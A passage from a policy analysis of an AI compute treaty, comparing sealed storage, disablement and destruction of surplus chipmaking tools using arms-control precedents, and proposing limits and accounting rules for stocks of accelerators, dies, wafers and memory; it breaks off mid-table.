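Iran stored its surplus centrifuges in the same plant as its working ones. It also moved about 2,000 machines there from Fordow, according to Iran Watch's *Iran Nuclear Deal Timeline*. Albright had wanted the spares kept away from the centrifuge plants. JINSA, an American think tank, argued for off-site storage under IAEA lock and key.

The table applies these choices to the base-case fab. It uses invented reinstallation times of nine months for tools stored elsewhere in the country and seven months for tools stored at the fab.

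| Location of the store | Months to reinstall and requalify | T in months |
|---|---|---|
| At the fab | 7 | 12.0 |
| Elsewhere in the country | 9 | 13.5 |
| Abroad | Tools do not return | 15.1 |

Storing surplus tools at the fab is cheapest because clean air, power and specialists are close by, and a replacement scanner has only a short way to travel. But the same conveniences would help a government that broke out, and ordinary traffic around the fab could hide the first signs of a seizure. If the tools were stored in another part of the country, moving them back to the fab would be visible, since an advanced EUV scanner weighs 180 tons. An isolated storage site would also be easier for other governments to attack as a last resort, and the owner might reject the site for that reason.

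Only storage abroad keeps the tools out of the government's reach. Iran accepted something similar for its uranium but not for its centrifuges. It could sell any uranium above 300 kg to foreign buyers. A party that sent its scanners abroad would worry that the host might keep them during an unrelated dispute, or delay a replacement its fab urgently needed. The parties could agree on a neutral host and require it to release replacements within a fixed time. The owner would also want to erase its production recipes before the scanners left.

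Two rivals could also hold each other's surplus tools. Each would lose its stored tools if it withdrew from the treaty, and each would have a reason to look after the other's. This would be much less useful if one side had far more surplus, or if either could make its own scanners.

### What happens when a seal breaks

Seals and cameras can show that a government has seized its tools, but they can't stop it. The value of the warning depends on how quickly the other parties act. Heinonen and Henderson expected that establishing almost any Iranian violation would take several months. Inspectors and intelligence agencies would first have to reach a technical judgement, then political leaders would have to accept it and persuade other countries. A broken seal makes the technical judgement easier but doesn't make the political steps much easier. If the parties take three months to agree on what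 has happened, they have 10.5 of the 13.5 months left.

The retaliation that Albright described could hurt the other parties even more. A government might open the store, return some scanners to the fab, and use them only for phone processors until the other parties met its demands. If they did nothing and the government later broke out, T would be back to 8.3 months. A treaty could reduce this risk by stating that any unauthorised removal counts as breakout and listing the sanctions that would follow. It should make an exception for emergencies such as fires, and require the owner to let inspectors reseal the tools within days.

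The other parties may also be unable to monitor the tools after the seizure. The Iranian law of December 2020 required Iran to suspend the JCPOA's special verification measures if sanctions relief did not come, and the Arms Control Association warned that a long suspension could leave gaps in the inspectors' knowledge. Satellites might show lorries leaving a site where scanners were stored, but they could not show how far engineers had got with reinstalling the scanners in the fab. The other parties would then have to rely on an estimate of the reinstallation time and should use a short estimate.

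### Where scanners differ from centrifuges

Iran had thousands of nearly identical surplus centrifuges, so its engineers could share the work of reinstalling them among many teams, and a few broken machines would not have mattered much. A fab may have only a handful of the scanners that limit its output, and each needs lengthy alignment by specialists. Reinstallation should therefore be slower than at Natanz, but also less predictable. In a fab with two EUV scanners, a damaged module that stopped one of them would halve output.

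Iran could also make its own centrifuges, while most countries with fabs depend on ASML for their scanners and much of the expertise to install them. If ASML withdrew its engineers after a breakout, an EUV scanner might take much longer than nine months to return to service, or might never work properly. Limits on spare parts would make reinstallation harder still. China, which is developing its own scanners, is the main exception. A treaty meant to last for decades shouldn't assume that only ASML will be able to reinstall scanners.

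Dependence on ASML for scanners also makes sealed storage more important for chipmaking tools than it was for Iran's centrifuges. Much of Iran's later capacity came from new and better centrifuges, and sealing the old ones could not stop Iran from adding them. For a country that can neither make nor buy scanners, the sealed tools may be the only way to expand quickly.

A scanner sealed for ten years might also not work at all, because electronics age, suppliers stop making parts, and the people who knew the machine retire. The other parties might welcome this, but the owner agreed to storage because it expected to keep a working machine. It would probably ask to rotate its tools, sending some to storage and bringing others back every few years. Rotation would preserve the equipment, but it would also give the fab's engineers regular practice in reinstalling it. Inspectors would at least learn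 how long reinstallation takes and could replace the assumed nine months with a measured figure.

Most of the centrifuges that Iran removed had been idle, whereas most tools in a commercial fab are making chips that people want to buy. In the base case, sealing three quarters of the tools would cut output by about 4.3 million phone processors a month. Whenever chips were scarce, the owner and its customers would press the treaty body to release the tools. Storage is easier to accept for equipment that isn't yet in use, such as the key tools that SMIC bought in advance.

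## Destroying or permanently disabling surplus tools

A government that seizes sealed scanners gets machines that worked when they were crated. If the treaty had required the owner to scrap them, the government would have to find new ones. Disablement is an intermediate option in which technicians damage or remove parts so that nobody can restore the machine within a stated time. The breakout time it adds depends on how long restoration takes and who could supply replacement parts.

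| Treatment | What the owner keeps | Source of the missing parts | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary disablement | A scanner with parts locked, disconnected or removed | The owner | Months |
| Permanent disablement | A scanner without parts that the country can't make | A foreign supplier, if it agrees | As long as the supplier needs, or never |
| Destruction | Scrap | None | As long as it takes to buy or build a new scanner |

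How long the same damage disables a tool can depend on the country. ASML relies on the German company Zeiss for its scanners' optics. Losing these optics would disable a scanner permanently in a country that Zeiss may not supply, but only temporarily in a country that can order a new set. A treaty should therefore state how long restoring a tool must take, and a technical annex should specify the damage needed to achieve this in each country.

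The Chemical Weapons Convention has such a rule for weapons plants that a state temporarily converts to destroy weapons. According to OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification*, reactivating a converted plant must take at least as long as reactivating one that is closed and under maintenance. Closing a plant means disconnecting its equipment and utilities, fitting blind flanges so that chemicals cannot enter or leave the vessels, and blocking road and rail access for heavy transport. The owner could reverse all of these steps, and the rule doesn't specify a minimum number of months. This mattered little because both kinds of plant had to be destroyed within ten years, but a chip treaty that relied on disablement for decades would need to specify a minimum reactivation time.

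### How much more time than storage

Suppose again that the treaty removes three quarters of the base-case fab's tools. After a breakout, the remaining quarter makes 110,000 accelerators a month from month 6. Sealed tools deliver their first accelerators in month 13, but destroyed tools never do. If the breakout quantity is five million, the results are far apart:

Storage: T = 13 + (5,000,000 − 770,000) / 440,000 = 13 + 9.6 = 22.6 months

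Destruction: T = 6 + 5,000,000 / 110,000 = 6 + 45.5 = 51.5 months

The table adds a third treatment, disablement that engineers need 24 months to reverse, including requalifying the tools. All figures are in months.

| Breakout quantity | All tools kept | Sealed storage | Disabled for two years | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 6.7 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 8.3 | 13.5 | 15.1 | 15.1 |
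| 3,000,000 | 12.8 | 18.1 | 29.3 | 33.3 |
| 5,000,000 | 17.4 | 22.6 | 33.9 | 51.5 |

Destroying surplus tools instead of storing them adds only 1.6 months to the breakout time for a million accelerators, a small gain for scrapping machines that may cost $250 million each. For five million accelerators, it adds almost 29 months. Five million would be about a quarter of the world's frontier AI chips, by the count that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. Destruction is therefore much more useful to a party that fears a rival's long build-up than to one that fears a single large training run.

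Disabling tools can work as well as destroying them if the tools stay disabled long enough. The remaining tools reach Q accelerators in month 6 + Q / 110,000, and a restored tool needs four months to produce its first chips. Disabled tools therefore contribute nothing if restoring them takes longer than 2 + Q / 110,000 months. The threshold is 11 months for a million accelerators and almost four years for five million.

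The last column assumes that the country obtains no new tools during the breakout. If it could replace all the destroyed tools within two years, the column for two-year disablement would apply instead. The 51.5 months may understate the delay, because the first accelerators would be almost four years old when the last ones left the packaging plant.

### The parts that are hardest to replace

The projection optics are the best candidates for destruction. EUV scanners focus their light with mirrors, because glass lenses would absorb it, and Potkin cites Zeiss as saying that the mirrors take months to produce. For a country that Zeiss refused to supply and that didn't already know how to make them, the delay would probably be years. Optics were also the main obstacle for the Chinese team that built a prototype EUV scanner.

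The light source is also very hard to make. It fires lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second to create a plasma at 200,000 degrees Celsius. But China seems closer to replacing the light source than the mirrors. A former head of light source technology at ASML now works at an institute in Shanghai, where his team filed eight patents on EUV sources in 18 months. Patents don't show that a source is powerful enough for a fab, and the most power a Chinese start-up has claimed is about 3% of what a commercial scanner needs. Even so, a treaty that destroyed light sources and spared the mirrors would depend on the part that China is more likely to replace.

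Wafer stages, which hold and move the wafer during exposure, are harder to judge. They must position the wafer to within nanometres, but a country with a strong precision engineering industry might copy them sooner than it could copy the mirrors. ASML and its suppliers know how long a new stage or light source takes to build, so the treaty body would have to ask them before setting a restoration time.

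Destroying DUV scanners probably gains less time, because Nikon makes them too and China has begun making its own. The same applies to etching and deposition machines, which several firms sell. For tools like these, a ban on new purchases may matter more than how thoroughly the surplus ones are destroyed.

### How missiles and chemical plants were destroyed

Arms control treaties describe destruction in great detail. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* counts 846 American and 1,846 Soviet missile systems eliminated. The two countries finished by 1 June 1991, three years after the treaty took effect, according to Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty*.

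The INF procedures below come from the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the treaty's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems*. The procedures for START, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, come from the Federation's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination of the Items*.

| Treaty and object | What the owner had to do | Who watched |
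|---|---|---|
| INF, missile stages | Burn them or blow them up, then crush or burn what remained | Inspectors, continuously until any burning ended |
| INF, Pershing II launchers | Cut the launching mechanism and chassis into two roughly equal pieces | Inspectors at the site |
| START, missile silos | Excavate to at least 8 metres or blast to at least 6 | Satellites, for another 90 days after the work ended |
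| START, heavy bombers | Sever the tail, remove the wings and cut the fuselage in two | Satellites, with a right to inspect |
| Chemical weapons, production plants | Physically destroy all the equipment and buildings | Inspectors at the site, checking each item on an inventory |

Both missile treaties required many of the cuts to be made away from assembly joints, because engineers can easily rejoin parts separated at a joint. Similarly, destroying a scanner's optics must involve sawing through the mirrors, because optics that are only unbolted can be reinstalled.

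The treaties also left some equipment usable. The Soviet Union had to destroy the launching mechanism of each SS-20 missile launcher, but only had to cut a piece at least 0.78 metres long from the rear of the vehicle's chassis. START had a similar rule for road-mobile launchers, which prohibited attachments that would lengthen the chassis again and let the owner use the vehicle for other purposes. A fab could similarly keep a scrapped scanner's pumps, cabinets and general electronics if none of them would be hard to replace in a new scanner.

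START's accounting rules would also suit chip tools. Under them, a silo counted as holding a deployed missile until its owner had finished destroying it by excavation or explosion. The INF Treaty covered training missiles and launchers as well as operational ones. The equivalent for scanners would be to cover machines in research laboratories and training centres, which a party might otherwise leave off the list.

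The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further because it covers factories. The owner must declare a factory's specialised equipment and spare parts, and submit a detailed plan at least 180 days before destruction starts. The owner must also destroy special moulds and metal-forming dies for making munition parts. For plants that made the most dangerous chemicals, owners had up to ten years, divided into three periods, and had to eliminate the surplus above an agreed level in equal steps during the first two. Equal steps would also help rival chipmaking countries, since none would have to scrap most of its tools before the others had begun. The convention could require owners to destroy ordinary equipment as well as specialised equipment because the parties wanted nothing from these plants. A treaty that lets a fab continue making phone processors has to be more selective about which equipment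 must be destroyed.

### The concrete at Arak

Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran stored its surplus centrifuges but disabled part of its unfinished reactor at Arak, which could have produced plutonium for weapons. Iran had to remove the calandria, the vessel that holds the fuel, and fill its openings with concrete so that nobody could use it in a reactor again. The International Atomic Energy Agency confirmed the work in January 2016. Iran kept the vessel and was still allowed a reactor at Arak if it followed a new design that would make much less plutonium.

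Hidden spare parts can weaken this kind of provision. In 2019, Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said on Iranian television that Iran had secretly bought a second set of the reactor tubes it was required to fill with concrete, and had not told the other side, which would have wanted those filled too. Tubes alone do not make a reactor core, and Salehi had reason to boast to a domestic audience. But if his account is true, inspectors verified the damage correctly but overestimated how long Iran would need to reverse it.

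Destruction is more vulnerable than storage to secret preparation, because a government that has scrapped its scanners can collect mirrors and stages for new ones without triggering any warning. To recover sealed scanners from storage, it would have to break the seals, which would alert the other parties. Inspectors would therefore have to count spare optics before the scanners are scrapped and keep looking for new optics afterwards.

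### Proving that the genuine part is gone

A fab could cheat by scrapping worn-out mirrors and hiding good ones. Inspectors would begin with the same checks as for sealed storage: test wafers, serial numbers and continuous observation of the parts. Scrapping then needs some further steps:

1. After printing the test wafers, the fab removes its photomasks and erases its production recipes.
2. Once technicians have taken out the optics, an engineer from the manufacturer examines them and tells the inspectors only whether they are genuine.
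3. Technicians cut through every mirror, and both sides sign a record of the destruction.

The missile treaties offer precedents for some of these checks. Each side could remove guidance equipment from its missiles before destroying them, which protected sensitive electronics. START inspectors read the unique identifiers on mobile missiles before elimination began. Scher and Thiergart propose a documented chain of custody for components in the AI chip supply chain, and similar records would help inspectors check the serial numbers.

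Inspectors can verify that a tool has been destroyed or permanently disabled without learning how Zeiss coats a mirror or how the fab prints a transistor. The manufacturer's engineer already knows the relevant secrets. Baker found that pressure to protect commercial and state secrets recurred in nuclear negotiations, but that states still accepted inspectors working close to sensitive information.

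This arrangement works less well for scanners made in the country under inspection, because the manufacturer may be helping to hide the good parts. Inspectors could instead choose a running scanner at random, measure a few properties of its optics, and use those measurements as a reference for the modules due for destruction. The measuring equipment could be designed to show only whether a module matches the reference. Somebody would have to develop this equipment, and both sides would have to trust it.

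### Scrap is a source of parts and knowledge

A treaty that counts only complete scanners would still allow a valuable trade in their components. China's EUV prototype contains parts salvaged from older ASML machines or bought second-hand, and Potkin reports that networks of intermediary companies sometimes hid the buyer. International banks regularly auction used chipmaking equipment, and auctions in China were still selling older ASML lithography machines in October 2025. Each critical module therefore needs its own inventory entry and destruction record. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty has a similar rule for AI chips, banning unauthorized salvage or resale of components from decommissioned chips.

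Dismantling a scanner can also teach people how to build one. In the Chinese project, around 100 recent graduates work on reverse-engineering components from EUV and DUV machines. Cameras film them disassembling and reassembling parts, and those who succeed receive bonuses. A government could do the same under cover of a scrapping programme. The INF Treaty dealt with a related problem by banning instruments that would collect data from missile stages as they burned. A chip treaty could have the manufacturer's staff dismantle the tools and restrict what local engineers may record, though a country whose own companies built the tools would already have this knowledge.

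### What the owner gives up

Destroying tools reduces the world's supply of phone processors as much as sealing them does, but nobody could reverse the loss during a shortage or if the parties later decided they had set the cap too low. Governments could compensate the owners, but the lost chip production would not return until someone built another fab. Destruction therefore makes more sense for idle tools and old scanners that the owner is about to replace.

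Governments may worry more about what happens if the treaty collapses. The INF Treaty ended on 2 August 2019, six months after the United States gave notice of withdrawal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). Neither the United States nor Russia could bring back the missiles destroyed almost three decades earlier, which was the purpose of destroying them. But both countries could still design new missiles, and the dispute that ended the INF Treaty was over a new Russian one.

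Destroying equal percentages of chipmaking capacity would not leave countries with equal chances of rebuilding it. If a chip treaty collapsed, ASML would probably be allowed to re-equip factories in the United States or Taiwan, but not necessarily in China. China would therefore risk more by destroying imported scanners, and would have good reason to insist on storing them instead, or to expand its own tool production first.

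The prospect of new domestic tools also reduces what the other parties gain from destruction. Potkin reports that China's new immersion DUV scanners, if they succeed, would give its chipmakers another source if foreign governments restrict exports further. The same scanners could replace destroyed ones. Unless the treaty also limits toolmaking, every new production line for scanners would shorten the delay that destruction is meant to create. Storing surplus tools has the same weakness, but the owner does not give up a working machine for a benefit that may soon disappear.

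### Proposals to dismantle the whole supply chain

*Systematically dismantle the compute supply chain*, a blog post from April 2026, goes much further than scrapping surplus tools. It proposes getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. Governments would buy out the companies and pay people who hand in unaccounted-for chips, perhaps well above the market price. Countries would check one another's compliance. They might also monitor former industry workers to make sure they weren't starting again in secret. The post distinguishes this from mass surveillance.

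The post's case for dismantling is that if governments recognise an extreme risk from AI late, they may drift into mass surveillance or start bombing data centres. It considers dismantling feasible because the most important factories are few and belong mainly to the United States and its allies. It identifies the United States as the main obstacle because the country is far ahead and is racing to build superintelligence.

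After complete dismantling, the country would no longer have a quarter of the fab to start production with, so it would have to rebuild before making its first accelerator. If d were ten years, the low end of the estimate by Scher and colleagues, and the new fab matched the base case, a million accelerators would take 122 months and five million would take 131. Q would hardly affect breakout time, whereas it has a very large effect when a country keeps some of its tools.

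The loss to civilian users is much harder to estimate. The post claims that consumers would lose little besides AI, because phones and laptops have not improved much in recent years. But people still need to replace the ones they have, and the base-case fab makes processors for them. The post also lists mines that supply material for silicon chips among the sites governments could shut down. A commenter asked whether TSMC would have to close entirely, and whether shutting the mines would end production of everything that uses high-quality silicon. A workable treaty would have to say which older fabs could stay open, and those fabs would have breakout times of their own.

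Scher and colleagues chose to gather existing chips in monitored facilities, which they describe as the only feasible option for now short of physically destroying every stockpile of AI chips. According to the blog post, dismantling becomes less effective over time because chipmaking technology spreads and there are more chips that a search could miss.

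## Limits on stocks of accelerators, dies, wafers and memory

A country could scrap every surplus scanner and still break out quickly if it had enough accelerators in a warehouse. In the base case, cutting the fab's tools to a quarter raises T from 8.3 months to 15.1. If the country also holds 500,000 accelerators when it withdraws, it needs to make only half a million more:

T = 6 + (1,000,000 − 500,000) / 110,000 = 6 + 4.5 = 10.5 months

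The stock removes 4.5 of the 6.8 months that the cap had added to breakout, although the fab at full capacity could have made that many accelerators in about five weeks. The same stock shortens breakout by more where a treaty has cut capacity more deeply, because the remaining capacity takes longer to make each accelerator.

| Share of tools left | T with no stock | T with 500,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
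| All | 8.3 months | 7.1 months |
| Half | 10.5 months | 8.3 months |
| A quarter | 15.1 months | 10.5 months |
| A tenth | 28.7 months | 17.4 months |

A stock is also useful before the country reaches Q. If other governments wreck the fab in month three, the country still has half a million accelerators, whereas it would have none if it had relied on new production.

### From boxed accelerators to half-finished wafers

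Unfinished goods can also serve as a stock. The times below assume an ordinary commercial pace and combine ECIA's figures for patterned layers with Epoch AI's figures for testing and packaging.

| Form of stock | Work still to do | Time until usable |
|---|---|---|
| Boxed accelerators | None | None |
| Tested dies and HBM stacks | Packaging and final tests | About 8 weeks |
| Finished wafers | Testing and dicing, then packaging | 9 to 12 weeks |
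| Wafers stopped halfway through the fab | The remaining layers, then all the steps above | 15 to 23 weeks |

Even the half-finished wafers would become accelerators before the base case's six-month delay ended. The wafers are also easy to store. At 44 good dies per wafer, 500,000 dies come from about 11,400 wafers, which fit in about 450 standard carriers.

Only wafers started as accelerators count toward the limit. A half-finished phone wafer cannot be finished as an accelerator, because its lower layers already contain the circuits of a phone processor. The limit on accelerator wafers can therefore be zero in a fab that is allowed to make only phone chips. Inspectors could spot a violation fairly easily, since an H100-class die is about eight times the size of a phone processor.

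A fab permitted to make accelerators is harder to constrain because it always has unfinished ones on the line. Epoch AI allows five months from starting a memory wafer to finishing the chip that uses it. If the lag for logic is similar, a fab that finishes 110,000 accelerators a month has about 550,000 more in progress. After withdrawal it keeps producing, so d is zero and T is 9.1 months, six months less than for a phone fab with the same tools. No ceiling on stocks can remove that advantage without stopping production. A ceiling can only prevent the fab from holding extra unfinished wafers on the line, which inspectors could detect by looking for wafers that have stopped moving.

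### When dies are as good as accelerators

Suppose the country holds the 500,000 accelerators as tested but unpackaged dies, with enough HBM for all of them. It can start packaging on the day it decides to break out, and the first accelerators are ready two months later. The time needed to finish all 500,000 depends on how many it can package each month.

| Packaging capacity per month | T with no stock | T with 500,000 dies | T with 500,000 accelerators |
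|---|---|---|---|
| 440,000 | 15.1 months | 10.5 months | 10.5 months |
| 110,000 | 15.1 months | 11.1 months | 10.5 months |
| 50,000 | 26.0 months | 22.0 months | 16.0 months |

If packaging capacity is ample, the packaging plant can package the whole stock of dies before the fab delivers new ones, so the stock shortens breakout as much as the same number of finished accelerators would. If packaging is the slowest step, the stock saves only the four months that the packaging plant would otherwise have stood idle.

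A stock of dies doesn't shorten breakout unless the country also has memory for them. Half a million H100-class accelerators need 40 million gigabytes of HBM. If the country has no HBM in stock, and its memory plants can supply only 110,000 accelerators a month from month six, T stays at 15.1 months however many dies it has. If it has memory for 200,000 accelerators, T is 13.3 months, and the other 300,000 dies go unused until more memory is made. Similarly, a stock of memory doesn't help a country that is short of dies. S should therefore count complete sets of dies and memory.

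### Huawei's dies and memory

Huawei stockpiled both dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for its Ascend accelerators. SemiAnalysis estimates that it obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, in violation of American export controls. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought the wafers in 2024 through a company called Sophgo, for roughly $500 million. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025) cites a lower count from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, of more than two million dies, along with enough HBM for over a year of production. Each Ascend 910C uses two dies, so 2.9 million dies would be enough for at most 1.45 million accelerators.

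Chinese companies bought most of the memory lawfully. The United States announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance from 31 December. SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China between those dates, out of 13 million that China acquired from all suppliers. Buyers had known about the plan even earlier, because it had leaked to Bloomberg in August, according to the think tank's report quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*.

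SemiAnalysis calculates that 13 million stacks would supply 1.6 million 910Cs, or about 1.3 million H100-equivalents. With enough dies, a stock of that size would be enough to exceed the base case's breakout quantity before any Chinese fab made a wafer. But the calculation does not account for packaging losses. At the 80% packaging yield that Epoch AI assumes, the memory would supply 1.3 million 910Cs.

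Huawei drew on these stocks for production for two years. SemiAnalysis puts shipments at 507,000 Ascend accelerators in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. These figures are roughly double those Just Security cites for SMIC's output, partly because they include accelerators with TSMC dies. Notebookcheck describes a teardown of an Ascend 910C that found a TSMC die and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. TSMC replied that the die was the same as one analysed in October 2024, and that the company had since stopped making and selling the chips.

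By 2025 memory had become scarcer than dies. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could have made 1,175,000 accelerators that year with enough HBM, which implies that dies for about 370,000 went unused. It forecast that output would fall to 250,000–300,000 in 2026 unless Huawei obtained more foreign memory.

Epoch AI now estimates 1.5 million Huawei chips for 2026, but only 240,000 use Chinese HBM, close to what SemiAnalysis had forecast. Another 430,000 are 910Cs that use up the old HBM stockpile, which lasted this long partly because of memory smuggled in 2025, and 80,000 use newly smuggled HBM. The remaining 750,000 are 950PRs, a new model that Huawei appears to have designed around slower, more plentiful memory. It has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C. The redesign doesn't make old components usable, because dies and memory have to match. For example, the stockpiled HBM stacks hold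 16 gigabytes each, while Huawei's newer 950DT needs 24-gigabyte stacks.

There are signs that the stockpile is nearly gone. The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* reports that the price of a 910C board rose from about 90,000 yuan to more than 110,000 during 2026. In November, Stan's *HBM smuggling* (2026) relayed a report that Huawei had told some customers to find their own HBM. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) says no Chinese manufacturer can yet produce HBM in volume, so even Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 may be too high.

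This history shows that recent output can be a misleading basis for estimating R. Huawei's shipments in 2025 averaged 67,000 a month, but Chinese HBM would support only about 20,000 a month on Epoch AI's figures for 2026. Using the higher figure as R would have mistaken the drawdown of a stock for continuing production. But an estimate based only on Chinese memory plants would have missed more than a million accelerators.

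### What a stock limit should count

As with a cap on production, the unit should reflect performance. The usual choice is the H100-equivalent, which Epoch AI calculates by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, or by using 16-bit operations if the chip doesn't support 8-bit ones. This measure ignores memory bandwidth, which limits some AI workloads more than arithmetic does. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would produce about one million H100-equivalents in 2028 using only Chinese HBM, but 2.8 million if the comparison used bandwidth. The cautious approach would be to count each chip by whichever measure gave the higher number.

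Factories need some working inventory, so the limit must allow for it. The allowance is easiest to set in weeks of output. A month's output in stock shortens breakout by about a month if the country can't produce faster after it withdraws. Allowing two weeks' worth of dies and two weeks' worth of boxed accelerators would therefore shorten breakout by at most about a month. At 110,000 accelerators a month, each allowance would cover about 50,000 accelerators.

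Accelerators, dies, wafers and memory should have separate limits. Under a single limit, a party could run down its wafers and dies and hold its whole allowance as boxed accelerators, which it could use at once. The treaty would also have to specify when each item starts and stops counting toward its limit.

| Item | How it counts | When it stops counting |
|---|---|---|
| Boxed accelerators | In H100-equivalents | When inspectors confirm installation at a monitored site |
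| Tested dies | By the performance of the accelerator they are for | When they enter a finished accelerator |
| Finished and part-processed wafers | By the number of dies printed on them | When the fab cuts up or scraps the wafer |
| HBM | In gigabytes, whatever package it is in | When it enters a finished accelerator |
| Goods in transit | Against the sender's ceiling | When the recipient's inspectors record their arrival |
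| Rejected dies | As good dies | When inspectors see them destroyed |
| Accelerators retired from data centres | As boxed accelerators | When inspectors see them destroyed or reinstalled |

The rule on HBM closes a gap that smugglers have already used. American controls applied to bare HBM, but companies could still ship it inside chips with low enough performance. ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right* describes how a design firm, Faraday, had Samsung's HBM packaged with a cheap 16-nanometre die and sent it to China. SemiAnalysis says these chips didn't work and believes the trade has stopped.

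Stock limits need a rule for goods in transit because months can pass between a chip's sale and its use. Chip vendors record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, and Epoch AI notes that installation can take weeks or months more. If the sender's responsibility ended when the goods left the factory, a party could keep a large stock outside the limit by leaving it permanently in transit.

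Rejected dies matter because there are so many of them. The base-case fab prints 63 dies on each wafer and 19 of them fail, so at full output it would produce 190,000 rejects a month. If a tenth of these worked well enough with their faulty circuits switched off, the fab would gain 19,000 usable dies a month. Retired accelerators could add more, since a data centre that replaces 300,000 chips is left with 300,000 old ones that still work.

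If a government announces a limit before it applies, buyers can stockpile in the meantime, as Samsung's shipments in December 2024 show. To prevent this, negotiators could apply the ceiling to anything acquired after a date already past. The parties would then have to use up, seal, export or destroy any excess.

The main argument against a tight ceiling is that companies hold stocks for good reasons. A country that imports its memory could face an earthquake or an embargo with only two weeks' supply. One compromise would let it keep a larger reserve of dies at home and the matching HBM in a neutral country. The reserve would still protect it against an accident at a fab, but after a breakout the dies would be useless until it found other memory. A party that makes its own HBM could evade this arrangement, so it would need a lower ceiling on dies.

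### Wafer and die accounting

Scher and Thiergart propose that governments declare their AI chips, inspectors count them, and cameras then make sure that none leaves its data centre. Inspectors could do the same for dies in a factory's stores. After the opening count, they would update the total each month:

expected stock = opening stock + good dies made − dies packaged − dies destroyed

If a physical count found fewer dies than expected, some would be missing. The weak point of this check is the number of good dies made, because inspectors know how many wafers the fab has finished but depend on the fab for its yield. If the base-case fab were allowed to make accelerators at its full rate of 440,000 dies a month, a 5% error in that number would hide 22,000 dies a month, or about two per wafer. To hide them, the fab would only have to report a yield of 66.5% instead of 70%, and yields vary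 by more than that for innocent reasons.

After a year, the hidden dies would total 264,000, or 0.6 months of output, and would shorten breakout by about that much if the fab kept the same tools. That is tolerable for a year or two. After ten years the same error would hide six months of output, although the oldest dies would be far behind current designs. The error accumulates because a false yield biases the count in the same direction every month, while random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of wafers.

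Inspectors can avoid most of the problem by counting every die, good or bad. The photomask fixes the number on each wafer at 63, so a fab that finishes 10,000 wafers must account for 630,000 dies. The fab hands over its rejects to be destroyed, so it would gain nothing by calling a good die a reject. The inspectors would learn the fab's yield, so the treaty would need strict confidentiality rules. Inspectors would also need to watch the wafers that the fab reports as broken, since each could carry 44 good dies.

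Packaging creates the same uncertainty again. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's remaining HBM shows how sensitive such a balance can be:

1. It begins with 13 million stacks and assumes that 80% went to Huawei, which comes to about 166 million gigabytes.
2. It subtracts the memory in about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, and allows for a packaging yield of 80%. Together these used about 122 million gigabytes.
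3. The remaining 45 million gigabytes, at the same yield, would supply 280,000 more 910Cs.

If the packaging yield were 90%, the remainder would supply 410,000 accelerators, but at 70% it would supply only 150,000. A change of ten percentage points changes the estimate by almost half because the remainder is a small difference between two large numbers. Epoch AI had to work without access to the factories, but inspectors with access could collect the failed packages and count the memory in them.

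### Chips without a known owner

Accounting that starts at the factory misses accelerators made before the treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are attributed to China and 3.36 million to "other" owners. These figures are probably in H100-equivalents, not physical chips, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's holdings at about five million H100-equivalents, or roughly 25% of the world's total.

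Much of the 4.5 million could probably be traced, so it is not a hidden stock. "China" in this count means chips that companies in mainland China bought through official channels. The "other" owners include smaller cloud companies, national laboratories, and firms that run their own models. One of the cloud companies, CoreWeave, has 850 megawatts of active data centre capacity, according to Epoch AI. At Koopmanschap and Barten's rate of about 10 megawatts per 10,000 H100-equivalents, CoreWeave alone could hold a quarter of the 3.36 million. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the rest, and so estimate that about a million chips are unaccounted for.

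No one has physically counted the 15.7 million chips either. Epoch AI derives most of that figure from chip sales and from analysts' estimates of each customer's share of Nvidia's revenue, and lists the remainder under "other". A 5% error in the traced total would be 785,000 chips, nearly as many as that million. Knowing who owns a chip also does not establish where it is, and Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house only 15% of the chips.

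The count also leaves out some of the stock that matters most for breakout: loose dies, wafers, HBM, and accelerators that Nvidia and other vendors have made but not sold. Before a ceiling could take effect, inspectors would have to visit the vendors' warehouses, packaging plants and server assemblers as well as the data centres.

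## Limits on spare parts, photomasks and consumables

The calculations so far assume that a fab can run indefinitely after its government withdraws from the treaty. But a fab uses chemicals every hour and wears out parts every month, and most countries import many of these supplies. If foreign suppliers stop deliveries when the government withdraws, production can continue only until the fab's stores run out. A treaty could therefore limit how much a fab may keep in store.

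Photomasks need a separate rule because a fab hardly uses them up. But each chip design needs its own set, so a fab that makes phone chips can't make accelerators until it has new masks. Withholding masks therefore lengthens d, the delay before the first accelerator. Limiting parts and chemicals doesn't change d, but it restricts the total number of accelerators the fab can make.

### What a running fab uses up

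A fab needs photoresist, the light-sensitive coating for each patterned layer, and gases for depositing and etching films. These steps leave the surface uneven, so a polishing machine presses the wafer against a rotating pad with a slurry of fine abrasive particles. The storage times in the table are rough because they vary by product.

| Input | Main suppliers | How long it keeps | What happens without it |
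|---|---|---|---|
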